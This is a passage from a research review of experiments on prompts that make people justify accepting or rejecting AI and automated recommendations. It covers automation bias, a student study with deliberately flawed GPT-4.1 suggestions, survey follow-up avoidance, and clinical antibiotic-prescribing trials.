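| They must check it, and people tend to over-rely on such aids | 2.59 |

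Even the best-informed group followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions. Skitka also notes that people made these errors after being told in training that they were primarily responsible for every decision.

The "Verify" message resembles a justification prompt in that it appears with each recommendation and calls for a check. But a student could ignore the message completely, whereas a compulsory prompt requires at least a rote reason.

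A more recent hiring experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked participants to select job applicants using a dashboard that displayed an AI system's recommendations. One group received general information about the system, another was told that it could make errors, and a third was told that they were responsible for the decision. Kupfer and colleagues expected the last two messages to make people process the information more systematically, and measured how intensively each participant checked the applicants' data.

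Participants who learned about possible errors checked more and rated their own decisions more highly, while those who learned that they were responsible did neither. Across the experiment, participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this is again a correlation, and more capable participants might do both.

The experiment found no effect of responsibility, but this is weaker evidence against one than it may seem. *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* (Spichak, 2024) reports 93 participants, or about 31 for each of the three instructions. An experiment with groups of that size can reliably detect only a large difference, of roughly 0.7 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

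Kupfer and colleagues' instruction was also about responsibility, which Wilkins distinguishes from accountability. Participants learned that the decision was theirs, not that anyone would question them about it. The result therefore doesn't contradict Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment. It suggests that a line such as "you are responsible for the final decision", which costs an organisation nothing to display, is a poor substitute for a person who asks questions.

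Telling people how the system goes wrong helped in both the flight task and the hiring task. Three further experiments by Skitka may partly explain why. In them, people saw an automated recommendation and a conflicting gauge reading side by side, with the reliability of each, and showed no general preference for the automated source. She concludes that people make commission errors mainly because they don't look at the other information, and less because they look at it and discount it. If so, asking users about a specific fact in the file should help more than asking them for a reason in general terms, because they have to open the evidence to answer.

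### A text box that nobody reads

The conditions in Lerner and Tetlock's review all require an audience. If answers to a justification prompt go into a database that nobody opens, users who know this are not accountable in the sense these experiments tested. They may still benefit from self-explanation, which doesn't depend on a reader.

Accountability depends on whether users expect someone to read their justifications, even if nobody ever does. In an experiment by Wilkins, 40 people played a computer simulation that required them to coordinate with an automated partner, with no authority figure supervising them. Half expected to be interviewed about their decisions afterwards, while the other half were told that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in both players' scores. León, Chiou and Wilkins describe a similarly designed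 experiment, also with 40 people, in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, whose title gives the direction of the effect.

Wilkins calls his results inconclusive. He measured whether the instructions made participants feel accountable by how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, and the groups did not differ significantly. The groups also differed in two ways at once, since one expected an interview and the other believed that their play left no record. A text box that nobody reads falls somewhere between these conditions, because it leaves a record but leads to no interview. Participants also shared resources with an automated partner, which is a different task from catching its mistakes.

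No one knows how long the expectation lasts. Most accountability experiments are short, and Wilkins lists the duration of the effect as an open question. This matters a great deal for a prompt that someone sees 60 times a day. On the first day, a reviewer may expect a manager to read what she writes. After a month without a single comment, she has good evidence that nobody does, and she has faced no consequences for writing entries such as "agree".

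Reading a sample might be enough to prevent this. If a reviewer decides 60 claims a day, a supervisor who read one reason in 50 would see about six a week and could ask about one or two of them. The reviewer would not know which cases would come up, so she would have some reason to be ready to explain any of them. The sample would need to include acceptances as well as overrides, because a reviewer who only gets questions about overrides will soon learn that accepting is safer. Checking the reasons against the file would also help, because otherwise the reviewers most likely to pass would be those who write well, whether or not they looked at the evidence.

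## Randomised experiments in which people justify accepting or rejecting AI output

Tao and colleagues tested the effect of a justification prompt directly in an experiment, whereas the research on learning and accountability offers only indirect evidence. They knew in advance which AI suggestions were bad, so they could measure both overreliance and underreliance.

### How the experiment worked

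The experiment took place in a data science course at a US university, as an exercise to prepare for a class discussion. Students had 20 minutes to write a short research proposal taking a position in a debate about teaching design and explaining how they would test that position with educational data. The drafts averaged 359 words.

GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, then generated eight suggestions for each draft, two each on the theory behind the proposal, the data, the analysis and the writing. In each pair, one suggestion was sound and the other had a deliberate flaw.

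| Subject | Flaw | What the flawed suggestion recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Fabrication | Citing an invented or misapplied theory, with fictitious references |
| Data | Ignoring the context | Adding an irrelevant source of data |
| Analysis | Invalid inference | Interpreting possible results in a way that did not follow logically |
| Writing | Wrong genre | Leaving the main hypothesis until after a long background passage |

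Students saw all eight suggestions at once and chose which ones the model should carry out. The instructors did not tell them to look for flaws, although the screen showed the usual note that AI content can include mistakes.

The main comparison was between 64 students who had to accept or reject each suggestion and write a brief reason for every decision, and 65 students who made the same eight decisions without giving reasons.

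A third group of 62 students used a screen, modelled on commercial writing tools, that let them accept all the suggestions, reject them all or accept some. A configuration error stopped students who chose "some" from selecting more than one suggestion, so their individual choices are unusable. The number of students who accepted every suggestion is still valid.

Tao and colleagues also checked 152 of the suggestions by hand. All the flawed ones had the intended flaw, but five of the 76 sound ones also had a defect. One of these addressed a writing problem that the draft did not have. Even a suggestion without defects might not suit what the student wanted to write. Some rejections of "sound" suggestions may therefore have been reasonable, which makes the measure of underreliance less exact than the measure of overreliance.

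### How the prompt changed students' decisions

Students accepted 41% of flawed suggestions with the prompt and 65% without it. Each student saw four flawed suggestions, and the decrease was statistically significant for each of the four flaws. Students accepted 86% of sound suggestions with the prompt and 81% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .27).

Tao and colleagues tested whether the prompt affected sound and flawed suggestions differently by comparing the odds of acceptance, which are the number of acceptances divided by the number of rejections. An acceptance rate of 80%, for example, means odds of 4. Using a statistical model that accounts for some students accepting more suggestions than others, they estimated that the prompt multiplied the odds of accepting a sound suggestion by 1.49 and the odds of accepting a flawed one by 0.27.

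The odds ratio for the interaction between the prompt and suggestion quality is 0.18 (0.27 divided by 1.49). It would be 1 if the prompt had changed the odds by the same factor for all suggestions. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.36, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The signal detection measures show the same pattern. Calculated from the average acceptance rates, sensitivity (d′) is 0.49 without the prompt and 1.31 with it, while the criterion moves only from −0.63 to −0.43. Students became slightly less inclined to accept suggestions in general, but they mainly got better at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

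The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people used AI advice to solve logic problems and estimate numbers from images. The researchers tested three other interventions: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words the model generated with low confidence, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. All three reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance (accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice).

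The evidence that the prompt stopped students from accepting every suggestion is weaker. Without the prompt, 20 of 65 students (30.8%) accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 10 of 64 (15.6%) with it. The difference was not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = .068).

Students who did not accept all eight also accepted fewer flawed suggestions with the prompt, about 30% compared with 49% without it. This comparison is rough because the prompt may have changed which students accepted all eight.

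### How much the prompt would help if fewer suggestions were flawed

Students made the correct decision (accepting a sound suggestion or rejecting a flawed one) 58% of the time without the prompt and 72.5% of the time with it. Half the suggestions were flawed, so 58% is the average of 81% and 35%, and 72.5% is the average of 86% and 59%.

Flaws are rarer in ordinary use, so the table shows what would happen if one suggestion in ten were flawed and students accepted flawed suggestions at the same rates as in the experiment.

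| Suggestions | Correct without prompt | Correct with prompt | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half flawed, as in the experiment | 58.0% | 72.5% | 14.5 |
| One in ten flawed, acceptance of sound ones stays at 81% | 76.4% | 78.8% | 2.4 |
| One in ten flawed, acceptance of sound ones rises to 86% | 76.4% | 83.3% | 6.9 |

The middle row is the more cautious estimate, because the rise from 81% to 86% was not statistically significant. Both estimates for one flaw in ten assume that the rates from the experiment carry over. They may not, because someone who rarely encounters a flaw may stop looking for one, and the students used the prompt in only one session. Tao and colleagues warn against treating their acceptance rates as estimates of acceptance in real use.

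With one flawed suggestion in ten, the gain would also disappear if the prompt lowered acceptance of sound suggestions by as little as 2.7 percentage points. The experiment was too small to rule this out. The estimate is an increase in acceptance, but its confidence interval includes a decrease of about four points.

The prompt also takes time. Among students who did not accept every suggestion, the median time for the decisions was 297 seconds with the prompt and 121 seconds without it, or about 22 extra seconds per suggestion. At that rate, giving reasons for 100 suggestions would add about 37 minutes.

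If half the suggestions were flawed, each additional correct decision would take about two and a half extra minutes. If one in ten were flawed and results for sound suggestions did not change, it would take about 15. That could be worthwhile for a medical decision but hardly for correcting a student's grammar.

Better decisions about suggestions may not lead to a better final product either. Tao and colleagues did not measure whether the revised proposals improved.

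### The reasons students gave

The students in the prompt group wrote 256 reasons for accepting or rejecting flawed suggestions. One researcher grouped them all into themes, checking unclear answers against the student's draft and the AI's suggestion. The other researchers then questioned the interpretations. This method does not measure whether independent readers would sort the reasons the same way, so the counts are approximate.

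For each of the four flaws, students who accepted a flawed suggestion most often justified it with a vague endorsement that would fit almost any suggestion, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable".

Other students relied on the rule of thumb that more evidence is better. One who accepted the fabricated theory wrote "extra evidence always nice", and others assumed that another source of data would make their results more credible. More evidence often helps, but only if it is real and relevant. People who had to explain in the experiments by Williams and colleagues similarly looked for general patterns and overlooked exceptions.

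Students also repeated the AI's argument as their justification, especially for its advice to delay the hypothesis. That advice came with claims of better flow, readability or structure, and students cited those benefits without considering whether a delayed hypothesis suited a short proposal.

Students gave better reasons for rejecting flawed suggestions, but the quality of those reasons depended on the flaw. Most students who rejected the invalid interpretation of results had spotted the faulty logic. Many who rejected the irrelevant data or the unsuitable structure explained why it didn't fit, but many others only said the change was unnecessary.

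Calling a change unnecessary can reflect careful thought. One student wrote that a national dataset could make the findings more general but was probably too much for a short proposal. Others wrote only "I don't need it", and some gave the reason "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion. Students could give short answers like these whether or not they had read the suggestions carefully.

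Students were less likely to identify fabrication than any other flaw. All 64 students in the prompt group received a suggestion with an invented or misapplied theory, but only 14 of those who rejected it mentioned a factual problem. Some of the 14 had tried to verify the theory or its source, some noticed that it conflicted with what they knew about learning, and some were just unsure whether it was true.

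More students rejected the theory because it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it. Of the 24 who gave this reason, 18 gave no other. Those 18 were right to reject the theory, but their reasoning would not have helped them detect an invented theory that supported their argument. It could also lead them to reject genuine evidence against their position, which a good proposal should address.

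The acceptance rates count these rejections as successes. Students with the prompt did avoid more flawed suggestions, but the rates overstate how often they recognised what was wrong. An organisation that wants reviewers to report errors so that developers can fix them needs to know the reviewers' reasons as well as their decisions.

Several students who caught the fabrication relied on their knowledge of learning theory. Tao and colleagues worry that such prompts mostly help people who are already well prepared, and could widen the gap between them and others. They couldn't test this because the exercise was anonymous and they had not measured what students knew beforehand. If they are right, a prompt would do little for a new employee who lacks the knowledge to question the system.

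### Possible causes of the improvement

Decisions improved a lot even though many of the reasons were poor, possibly because students thought more than they wrote. A student might reread the draft, realise that a suggestion didn't fit and type only "unnecessary". The poor reasons may also have come largely from students the prompt didn't help, since students gave the most superficial reasons when they accepted flawed suggestions.

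Tao and colleagues argue that decisions improved because students had to put their reasons into words. They had expected that deciding on each suggestion separately would make students more selective, but this made little difference on its own. Of the students who decided this way without giving reasons, 30.8% accepted everything, compared with 32.3% of those who could accept all the suggestions with a single choice.

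That comparison doesn't rule out time as the cause. A click takes a second or two, whereas students with the prompt spent about 22 extra seconds on each suggestion. They spent some of that time typing but may also have read more carefully, and a pause might have helped them just as much.

One comparison weakly suggests that time is not the whole explanation. Students with the prompt who accepted everything, including every flaw, took a median of 123 seconds, almost the same as the more selective students without the prompt. The evidence is weak because those who accepted everything had to spend part of that time typing and may have been less interested in the exercise from the start.

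The prompt may also have hinted to students that some suggestions were bad. Tao and colleagues think this can't be the whole explanation, because students did not reject more of the sound suggestions. That is a good argument against general suspicion, but a hint could also make students check each suggestion more carefully and so reject mainly the flawed ones. However, the "Verify" message in Skitka's flight task was also a hint to check, and it had no effect.

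Accountability is a less likely explanation, because students in both groups were anonymous, received no grade and knew that a class discussion would follow. Those given the prompt may still have expected an instructor to read their reasons. Tao and colleagues suggest the effect could be larger in graded work, where students would have more to gain from writing a good reason.

The improvement is larger than the experiments by Koriat and colleagues would suggest, since writing reasons that supported an answer did not improve their participants' calibration. One reason may be that the students, unlike Koriat's participants, could check each suggestion against a proposal they had just written.

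Separating these causes would require another group of students who spend as long writing about each suggestion without evaluating it, for example by summarising the suggested change. If they rejected as many flawed suggestions as students who gave reasons, the benefit would come from time and attention, and a designer could choose a less demanding task. Tao and colleagues propose such a condition but note that it would be less realistic.

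### Experiments that ask users for something else

Few studies test anything similar, and none of those below isolates the effect of making users justify accepting or rejecting AI output. Tao and colleagues knew of only one earlier study that required this of students learning to write with AI. In *From tool to scaffold*, Alshehri, Lamouchi and colleagues (2026) had students keep logs of their prompts, the AI's output, and their reasons for accepting or rejecting it. Students' writing became more fluent, and they rated their own critical thinking about digital tools more highly.

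The logs were one part of a course that also taught a structured way of working with AI, so the gains could have come from the teaching. Alshehri and colleagues also did not measure whether students accepted bad suggestions, such as invented references. Students could still accept these even if they felt more critical and wrote more fluently.

#### Questions about an AI system's plan

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review AI output for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. For each task, participants saw the AI's step-by-step plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained an error, such as a missing step.

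One group of participants selected a step and identified an assumption behind it, by choosing from a list or writing their own answer. Another group named the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". All participants then wrote feedback on the plan and the draft, and the researchers checked whether they had noticed the error.

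People who identified assumptions missed fewer errors than people who considered what might happen if a step changed (p = .008 after correction for multiple comparisons). But no group with a prompt differed significantly in accuracy, overreliance or underreliance from the group that clicked "Proceed". According to the abstract, the assumptions prompt was the most effective at reducing overreliance, so readers could think it clearly beat having no prompt.

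In the unadjusted results, the people who identified assumptions gave the most accurate feedback of the four groups. But in a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, their odds of giving accurate feedback were only 0.45 times those of people who had no prompt, which makes the results harder to interpret.

The adjusted analysis exactly reverses the order of the four groups. It also reverses the result for the tasks, since participants appear more accurate on plans with errors than on plans without them. This could happen if the model had predicted inaccurate rather than accurate feedback, in which case the same figure would favour the assumptions prompt. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment is poor evidence for either a benefit or a harm.

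Participants found the question about changing a step more helpful, even though the people who answered it missed the most errors. How helpful people find a prompt is therefore a poor guide to how well it works.

Ghosh and colleagues also say, incorrectly, that the 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues required users to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. None of its three forcing designs required this, so the experiment is not earlier evidence that justification prompts work.

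#### Confidence ratings and reflective questions

In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes. They answered each question alone, then saw the AI's suggestion, and then received one of six kinds of support. In a group labelled "human feedback", participants entered how confident they were. In another group, the AI asked questions that encouraged them to reflect on its suggestion.

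When the AI was wrong, participants who had answered correctly on their own switched to a wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases, so they had room to improve. But neither entering a confidence level (p = .67) nor receiving reflective questions (p = .30) significantly improved accuracy.

A confidence rating doesn't include a reason, so this result doesn't show that justification prompts fail. It fits learning research showing that describing one's own understanding helps less than explaining the material. Each group also had only 18 people, so the experiment could have missed a useful effect.

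The paper is inconsistent about the other kinds of support. The abstract reports that accuracy improved significantly with text explanations, the AI's confidence levels and a chart of past performance. But the detailed results show significant improvements for visual explanations and the AI's confidence levels, and only a borderline result for the chart. These contradictions are another reason not to rely heavily on the paper's findings.

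Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, asked 204 people to judge whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. An AI system gave some of them explanations and gave others the relevant information as questions. People recognised flawed statements better with the questions than with explanations or no feedback.

MIT Media Lab's project page, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, calls these questions "AI-supported self-explanations" and reports that they made people want to verify the information with other sources. The comparison supports asking people to think for themselves instead of giving them an argument to accept.

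Danry and colleagues asked participants questions but did not require them to write answers, and the participants were judging statements, not a recommendation that might be wrong. The study compared the questions with explanations from a system that was always correct, so its results can't show whether such questions help people notice a system's own mistakes.

#### Questions that reduce checking

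Answering a question can also make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock or finding a flat. Each task had strict requirements, and two of the three responses each person received broke one. The assistant first asked half the participants two questions about their preferences.

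People who answered these questions spent less time checking the responses and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were also more satisfied and felt the assistant understood them better.

They were especially likely to miss an error in the part of the response that a question had addressed. In the smart lock task, for instance, someone had to install the lock within a week, and the assistant asked whether the participant wanted to do it themselves or have somebody else do it. A response could respect that choice but still miss the deadline. Seeing their choice respected may have made participants think the rest of the arrangement was right too.

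The assistant asked users what they wanted before it answered, while a justification prompt asks about an answer the user has already seen. The responses also reflected users' preferences, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of answering questions from that of receiving a more personal response. Even so, it shows that making users contribute something does not automatically make them more critical. As more assistants ask such questions, a justification prompt may have to counteract confidence that an earlier question helped create.

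## Experiments in which only disagreement takes extra work

If users have to explain only their disagreements, they could accept wrong recommendations to avoid the typing. Tao and colleagues could not test this because their prompt asked users to explain both agreement and disagreement. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which people had to correct any AI output they rejected, and from surveys in which some answers lead to further questions.

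### When an override is worth the effort

A simple decision rule illustrates why the extra work matters. Suppose a user believes there is a probability p that a recommendation is wrong. B is what the user gains by overriding a wrong recommendation instead of accepting it, L is what they lose by overriding a right one, and d is the extra effort of overriding compared with accepting, all on the same scale. On average, an override then brings

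pB − (1 − p)L − d,

which is more than zero when

p > (L + d) / (B + L).

If B and L are both 10 and overriding takes no extra effort, the user should override whenever the probability that the recommendation is wrong exceeds 10/20, or 0.5. If a one-sided prompt adds effort worth 2, the threshold rises to 12/20, or 0.6. A user who thinks a recommendation is 55% likely to be wrong would now accept it.

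| Invented case | B and L | d | Override if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Reason needed only for overriding | 10 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Reason needed for both, equal effort | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Reason needed for both, but agreeing takes half the effort | 10 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Reason needed only for accepting | 10 | −2 | 0.40 |
| Reason needed only for overriding, user has little at stake | 3 | 2 | 0.83 |

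A two-sided prompt restores the original threshold only if justifying agreement takes as much effort as justifying disagreement. Agreement may be quicker to justify, because the system has often supplied an argument the user can repeat, as some students did in Tao and colleagues' study.

The last row shows why the same prompt could affect some users much more than others. B and L are the stakes as the user feels them. A wrongly refused claim may cost the homeowner thousands, but a reviewer who never hears about it again loses very little by accepting the refusal, so having to fill in even a short text box can change the reviewer's decision.

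Users don't do this calculation, and the rule leaves out some possible effects of a prompt. Writing a reason could change the user's estimate of p, as the research on self-explanation suggests. A one-sided prompt could also make users less likely to look for errors, since finding one only leads to more work. But if the prompt changes only effort, it shifts the criterion without improving discrimination, so users should override less often, accepting more wrong recommendations and rejecting fewer right ones.

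*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar rule for people who can either accept an AI system's answer or work out their own. If the reward for a correct answer and the penalty for a wrong one are both 10, and the effort of working it out counts as a loss of 2, a rational person accepts the AI's answer even when it is up to 10 percentage points less likely to be right than their own. Working out an answer takes this effort even without a prompt, so asking users to justify only disagreement adds to a disadvantage that disagreement often already has.

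Holstein and colleagues tried to reduce overreliance by paying people for the extra effort of answering independently. They had 180 people classify distorted images with AI advice. A bonus for correct independent answers reduced overreliance and improved results when it applied only to images on which the AI was unsure. When it applied to every image, it encouraged participants to pursue the bonus at the expense of performance. Pushing users away from accepting advice can therefore backfire too, and designers who ask for a reason only when users accept may run this risk.

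### An experiment with required corrections

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested what happens when rejecting AI output takes more work than accepting it. They asked 2,784 people in the US to check ten greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly read from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Each screen showed the table, the figure and the rules for a valid figure, and participants had to say whether the figure was correct.

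Half the participants, chosen at random, had to type the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. The researchers also varied whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, and whether participants could earn a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. Neither made a meaningful difference. The scores cover the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

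Participants who had to type a value flagged fewer figures as wrong. They missed more errors but made fewer false corrections, as the decision rule predicts. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others (p = .028), or about one more correct answer for every seven people. After adjusting for participants' characteristics and the time they spent, accuracy was unchanged, because the drop in false corrections offset the drop in justified ones.

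The abstract reports that requiring corrections reduced engagement and made people more likely to accept incorrect suggestions, but it omits the fall in false corrections and the result for accuracy. Someone who read only the abstract would probably conclude that requiring corrections made people worse at the task. The requirement did make them worse at catching errors, which is the main concern if a missed error does more harm than a false correction.

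The balance between the two mistakes also depends on the figures the researchers chose. Four of the seven were wrong, so for accuracy to rise, the rate of false corrections must have fallen by at least a third more than the rate of missed errors rose. One table, for BlackBerry, may account for much of that fall. The AI's figure was correct, but recognising this required knowing two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. A requirement that discouraged people from flagging anything would raise scores on that table without making anyone better at checking.

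#### How a correction differs from a reason

Typing a corrected value is a different task from giving a reason, because participants had to find the value in the table. Someone who suspected an error but could not find a better figure might conclude that the AI was right, so requiring a value may have prevented some false corrections by making people check their suspicions. If a text box accepts rote reasons, users can fill it in without checking.

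On the other hand, having to supply a correction may especially discourage users from disagreeing when the error is hard to fix. Participants caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, where the right value was elsewhere in the table. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the task's definitions to recognise. In such cases, a reason would be easier to give than a correction, because a user can explain a doubt without knowing the right answer.

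Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's output and another correct what the first group flags, so that flagging creates no extra work for the people doing it. This split would be harder to arrange when the extra work is giving reasons, because only the person who made a decision knows why they made it.

Attitudes towards AI also predicted accuracy better than demographic characteristics did. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those with a less favourable view of AI flagged more figures, caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also made more false corrections. Users who like AI already tend to accept too much of its output, so a prompt that discourages disagreement could add to their most common mistake.

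Ten tables may have been too few to show the full effect. Beck and colleagues note that a required correction could feel more burdensome as a task goes on. They also leave open whether loan officers would behave similarly if they had to document and justify each rejection of an AI recommendation.

### How survey respondents learn to avoid follow-up questions

Survey researchers have studied this kind of avoidance for much longer. Many surveys use filter questions, such as whether a household bought shoes in the last three months, and only a "yes" leads to further questions about the price and the buyer. If the follow-ups come straight after each "yes", respondents can learn that "no" makes the interview shorter. If all the filter questions on a topic come first, respondents answer them before they find out about the follow-ups. Comparing the two orders shows how much expecting extra questions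 changes people's answers.

Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues (2011), in *The effects of asking filter questions in interleafed versus grouped format*, found that the order of filter and follow-up questions generally affected answers. The effect grew as respondents answered more filter questions, and it was larger when the follow-ups were harder. If users respond similarly to justification prompts, a demanding prompt would discourage more overrides than an easy one.

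Eckman (2021), in *Underreporting of Purchases in the US Consumer Expenditure Survey*, reports the size of the effect in two later experiments. When follow-ups came straight after each "yes", the share of "yes" answers was 3.3 percentage points lower in face-to-face interviews with 304 people in Maryland (p = .066), and 11.4 points lower in a US web survey of 1,215 people (p < .001). Eckman estimates that respondents underreport purchases by about five points in three sections of the expenditure survey, which is used in the official measure of US inflation. She based this estimate on a separate web survey and a statistical model because she could not experiment on the expenditure survey itself.

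Fewer "yes" answers don't prove that people are avoiding questions, because some people tend to say yes to anything. The order that produces more "yes" answers could therefore be the less accurate one. Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014) tested this by comparing answers from a telephone survey with administrative records. They found strong support for deliberate underreporting and less support for the tendency to say yes, but the underreporting did not always occur. Some answers in the 2011 experiment could also be checked, and there was no evidence that asking the filter questions first made them more accurate.

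#### A follow-up that asks for written examples

A more recent online experiment, reported in *Asking follow-up probes for selected responses in survey scales can affect responses* (Wright, 2026), used follow-ups that closely resemble a one-sided free-text prompt. Wright asked 1,048 people twelve questions about their mental health, each with two possible answers. In one of two randomly assigned groups, anyone whose answer suggested a problem had to describe an example in at least 50 characters, while anyone who gave the other answer went straight to the next question.

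People with the follow-ups gave an average of 3.26 worrying answers out of 12, compared with 5.17 for those without them. The groups answered the first question almost identically, and the gap between them then widened, though unevenly.

| Question | Worrying answers without follow-ups | Worrying answers with follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.2% | 38.1% |
| 4 | 27.8% | 15.8% |
| 7 | 50.9% | 31.4% |
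| 10 | 43.5% | 16.6% |
| 12 | 42.7% | 23.4% |

The most likely explanation is that people learned from experience which answer took longer. Every participant received $2, but those with follow-ups took 7.2 minutes on average and the others took 3.0 minutes. If a one-sided prompt in an AI system has a similar effect, a trial that measures only each user's first few decisions could miss it.

Wright also considers explanations other than saving time. Describing one bad experience may make it harder to recall others, or may change how serious a problem has to be before someone reports it. The follow-ups may also have made people think more carefully about each question. There were no records to show which group's answers were more accurate. An organisation that sees fewer overrides after introducing a prompt faces the same difficulty, because the drop could mean that users have stopped making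 bad overrides or that they have stopped reporting errors.

These respondents were also volunteers with little reason to care about the results. The effect may be smaller among doctors or insurance reviewers, who have professional standards and possibly a supervisor. But they work for much longer than a three-minute survey, and the time they save by agreeing adds up.

One possible remedy is to have users decide a batch of cases before giving reasons for their overrides, as in surveys that ask all the filter questions first. This would probably work only for the first batch, because users would then know that overrides require reasons. The reasons may also be worse. Kreuter and colleagues found more missing answers when follow-up questions were delayed, and *A Qualitative Study on the Effects of Grouped versus Interleafed Filter Questions* presents evidence that this order may be more mentally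 demanding.

### Whether to ask only for disagreement

A one-sided prompt is easiest to justify when a system is usually right and its users override it too often, as in sales forecasting. Fildes and Goodwin report in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* that staff at four companies made excessive adjustments to statistical forecasts. Some adjustments are sensible, such as when the forecast omits next month's promotion, but others reflect only a feeling that the forecast doesn't look right. Having to write a reason could discourage adjustments based only on a feeling while barely affecting the sensible ones, since "promotion in March" takes a few seconds to type.

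*Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* describes an experiment from 2000 that supports this argument. It started from the premise that forecasters often change reliable statistical forecasts unnecessarily. People made better use of the forecasts when they had to record a reason for changing one. They also did so when the forecast was the default and they had to explicitly request a change. The second method did not require a reason, which suggests that a small obstacle may be enough to prevent some needless changes.

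Suppose that 95 of 100 recommendations are right, and that users override 12 of the right ones and 3 of the 5 wrong ones, so they handle 86 cases correctly. If a prompt that adds work only to disagreement cuts overrides to 4 of the right recommendations and 2 of the wrong ones, users handle 93 correctly. They miss one more error but avoid eight mistaken overrides, which is worthwhile unless a missed error does more than eight times the harm of a mistaken override.

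That condition may not hold where people review AI recommendations to catch rare but serious errors. If a system is right 95% of the time, most of a reviewer's value may come from the other 5% of cases, and a one-sided prompt makes it more tiresome to disagree in those cases. The prompt may also deter the busiest users rather than those most likely to be mistaken. Some of the users it deters may have noticed a real problem that is hard to put into words.

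The argument for a one-sided prompt also assumes that someone knows how often overrides are mistaken, which requires checking a sample of overrides and acceptances against the correct answers. Once the prompt is in place, a falling override rate could wrongly suggest that the system has improved. Wright similarly warns researchers against comparing surveys that use selective follow-ups with surveys that don't. Even if overrides are usually mistaken at first, this could change when the system is used on new kinds of cases, and the prompt would still discourage users from reporting the system's errors.

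A two-sided prompt avoids most of this bias, and Wright similarly suggests asking a follow-up question after either answer in surveys. But it takes much more time. At the 22 extra seconds per suggestion in Tao and colleagues' experiment, a reviewer with 60 claims a day would spend 22 minutes on reasons. If she had to explain only her overrides and made six, she would spend about two minutes. Most of the additional reasons would be for routine agreement, where there is often little to say.

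A designer could reduce the writing by asking for a reason in a random tenth of cases, whether the user agrees or disagrees. The reviewer would then write about six reasons a day, and she could not avoid any of them by agreeing. However, most overrides would have no recorded reason, which may be unacceptable where colleagues or the person affected need to know why someone departed from the recommendation. Public agencies that require reasons for departures, for example, could not rely on a random sample alone. They could require a reason for every override and for a random sample of acceptances, although agreeing would still take less work on average.

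## Clinical trials of prompts that ask doctors to justify an order

In medical trials, researchers randomly assigned whole clinics to use one-sided prompts for 18 months. The doctors were treating their own patients and had time to get used to the prompts, whereas the students in Tao and colleagues' experiment used theirs in a single session.

The advice in these trials came from rules that experts wrote based on clinical guidelines, such as not prescribing antibiotics for a cold, whereas an AI system learns from data and can be wrong in ways nobody anticipated. The advice against a drug or test also appeared after the doctor had chosen it, while many AI systems make a recommendation before the user has formed a view.

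### How an accountable justification prompt works

Persell, Friedberg and colleagues (2013), in *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, set out the design in the protocol for a trial called BEARI. The trial aimed to reduce antibiotic prescribing for colds, acute bronchitis and flu. Viruses cause the vast majority of such infections in adults, and antibiotics don't work against viruses. The prompt had four steps:

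1. The doctor orders an antibiotic and enters a diagnosis for which guidelines advise against one.
2. An alert summarises the guideline and explains that any reason the doctor gives will go into the patient's record, where colleagues can see it.
3. The doctor either cancels the order, which requires no explanation, or ticks a box and types a reason. There is no list to choose from.
4. If the doctor goes ahead without typing anything, the record will state that the doctor gave no justification.

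The doctor can therefore leave the field blank, but colleagues will be able to see that. A few words of any kind may look better than the automatic line, so the design discourages blank entries more than rote ones.

The alert did not appear for patients whose records listed certain other conditions, because the guideline was less likely to apply to them. This spared doctors some inappropriate warnings.

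Persell and colleagues give three reasons why the prompt might work. It tells doctors that the guidelines advise against the prescription, it exposes their decision to colleagues' judgement, and it makes not prescribing the default, since only prescribing takes an extra step. The third reason includes the avoidance of effort seen in the survey experiments. The researchers don't list self-explanation. They suspected that many doctors already knew the guidelines and prescribed antibiotics for other reasons, such as feeling pressure from patients, so they weren't relying on the prompt to make doctors think the case through.

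### The antibiotic trial

The BEARI trial involved 248 clinicians (doctors and advanced practice nurses) at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. It tested two interventions besides the justification prompt. "Suggested alternatives" offered clinicians a list of other treatments, along with leaflets for the patient. In "peer comparison", clinicians received regular emails comparing their rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the colleagues who had the lowest rates.

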